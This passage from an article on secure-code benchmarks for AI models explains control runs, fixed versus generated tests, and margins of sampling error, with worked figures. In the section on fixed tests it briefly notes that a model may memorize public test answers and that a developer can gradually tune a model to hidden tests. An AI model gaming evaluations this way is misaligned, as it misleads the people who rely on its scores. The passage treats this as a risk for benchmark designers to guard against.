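Using recent vulnerabilities reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues built a new set of 82 evaluation tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript, favouring vulnerabilities fixed in 2026. The benefit lasts only until companies train models on newer data, so the tasks need regular replacement. Private tasks stay useful longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the benchmark.

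### Control runs and their limits

Before grading models with a benchmark, its builders can run it on programs whose verdicts they already know. Wu and colleagues used four such controls for the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

| Program | Functional tests | Security tests | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fix | pass | pass | The task is impossible or the tests are wrong |
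| Original vulnerable code | pass | fail | The security tests miss the known vulnerability |
| Empty solution | fail | fail | The tests give credit for missing code |
| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | pass | fail | The security tests read the text and not the behaviour |

Benchmark designers can easily overlook the empty solution. In the final check of 762 tasks, the official fix passed every time, but the empty solution received credit on eight. In most of these, the service couldn't start without the missing code, so every attack failed. Wu and colleagues removed all eight, along with the other tasks based on the same vulnerabilities.

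Passing the four controls shows that a benchmark can distinguish one vulnerable program from one secure program, but not that its tests classify other solutions correctly. The maintainers' Markdownify test described earlier accepts the official fix and rejects the vulnerable code, but it also rejects four safe alternatives.

An experiment that Wu and colleagues cite in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* suggests how large this gap can be. Researchers had AI models write tests for 619 repair tasks. With the best reported set-up, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the official fix in 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch in a larger sample and rejected every incorrect one. The researchers used each benchmark's official tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, so some labels may be wrong.

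A security benchmark therefore needs several secure and several vulnerable programs for each task. For the file service, a useful set would be:

- version A
- a secure version that compares paths folder by folder
- version B
- version B with only the prefix fault repaired
- version B with only the sharing fault repaired

The tests should accept the first two and reject the rest. The half-repaired versions matter because an agent may well fix one fault and leave the other. If a test checks for a helper call, the builders can add a vulnerable program that calls the helper but ignores its result. That program could expose a faulty test that the comment control misses.

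Adding tests without such controls can replace one error with another. In the SWE-ABS project, researchers strengthened SWE-bench Verified and found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on behaviour specific to the official patch. They revised or removed those tests, which could have rejected correct patches that behaved differently.

### Fixed tests or generated ones

A fixed test suite gives every model the same inputs and lets anyone repeat an old result. But once the tests are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may learn the answers. Keeping the tests hidden helps, although a developer who submits many versions and sees the score each time can still gradually tune a model to them.

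Generated inputs are harder to memorize than fixed ones. If the property is "no file outside the user's folder is returned" and the inputs change on every run, the most reliable way to pass is to enforce the rule. A model could still learn patterns in the generator's output, though. If the generator never produces a backslash, a program can pass every time and still be vulnerable to attacks that use one.

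Generated inputs are also less repeatable. Suppose two models write exactly the same code, including the prefix fault, and each program faces its own 1,000 inputs from the token generator described earlier. The test catches the fault in each program with a probability of 63%. The chance that it fails one program and passes the other is therefore

2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 47%.

If both programs face the same inputs, they get the same verdict. This suggests a way to combine the advantages of both kinds of test:

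1. Collect the programs from all the models under comparison, including the older ones.
2. Choose new random seeds, generate one set of inputs and run it on every program.
3. Run the same inputs on the known secure and vulnerable programs, and publish the resulting *R* and *D*.
4. Publish the seeds, the inputs and the exact version of the generator, and use new seeds for the next comparison.

Each new comparison needs to include older models, because a new set of inputs may be easier or harder than the last, and that difference could be mistaken for a change in the models. A few fixed tests for the most important known attacks are also worth keeping, since random inputs might miss one.

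The measured *D* and *R* are estimates. If the tests catch 45 of 50 known vulnerable programs, *D* is 90%, plus or minus about 8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method, with code, for correcting an AI judge's score and calculating a confidence interval for it. The same formula applies when tests replace the AI judge. But if a newer model makes different mistakes from those in the known programs, the correction will be wrong no matter how many known programs are used.

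### Sampling error

Even perfect tests would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks. If a model secures a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 25% on 150 independent vulnerabilities has a margin of error of 6.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%. Halving the margin would take four times as many vulnerabilities.

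The Last Secure Code Benchmark has 450 tasks, but they aren't independent, because a model that avoids a vulnerability at one size is more likely to avoid it at another. Claude Fable 5 avoided 18 vulnerabilities at all three sizes, 20 at two and 19 at one. Treating each vulnerability as a group of three related tasks gives a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 4 if all the tasks were independent.

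When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ help to separate them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both secured 62 tasks. Claude Fable 5 alone secured another 51, and GPT-5.6-Sol alone secured another 49. That two-task difference is 0.4 percentage points, and the margin of error would be more than 4 points even if all the tasks were independent, so the benchmark can't show which model writes secure code more often. GPT-5.6-Sol's 21.5-point rise with a security reminder, however, is far too large to be chance.

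Fiedler recommends calculating such margins by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the existing results and measuring how much the difference between the two models varies. Each draw should keep together both models' results on a task and, for this benchmark, the three tasks that come from one vulnerability.

Imperfect tests make sampling error more serious because they shrink the difference testers are trying to detect. With perfect tests, a rise from 40% to 50% exceeds its margin once each model has attempted about 190 independent tasks. In case 1, the same improvement appears as a rise from 50% to 55%, which exceeds its margin only after about 760 tasks per model. Correcting the scores with the formula doesn't reduce that number, because dividing by *D* − *R* doubles both the difference and the margin.
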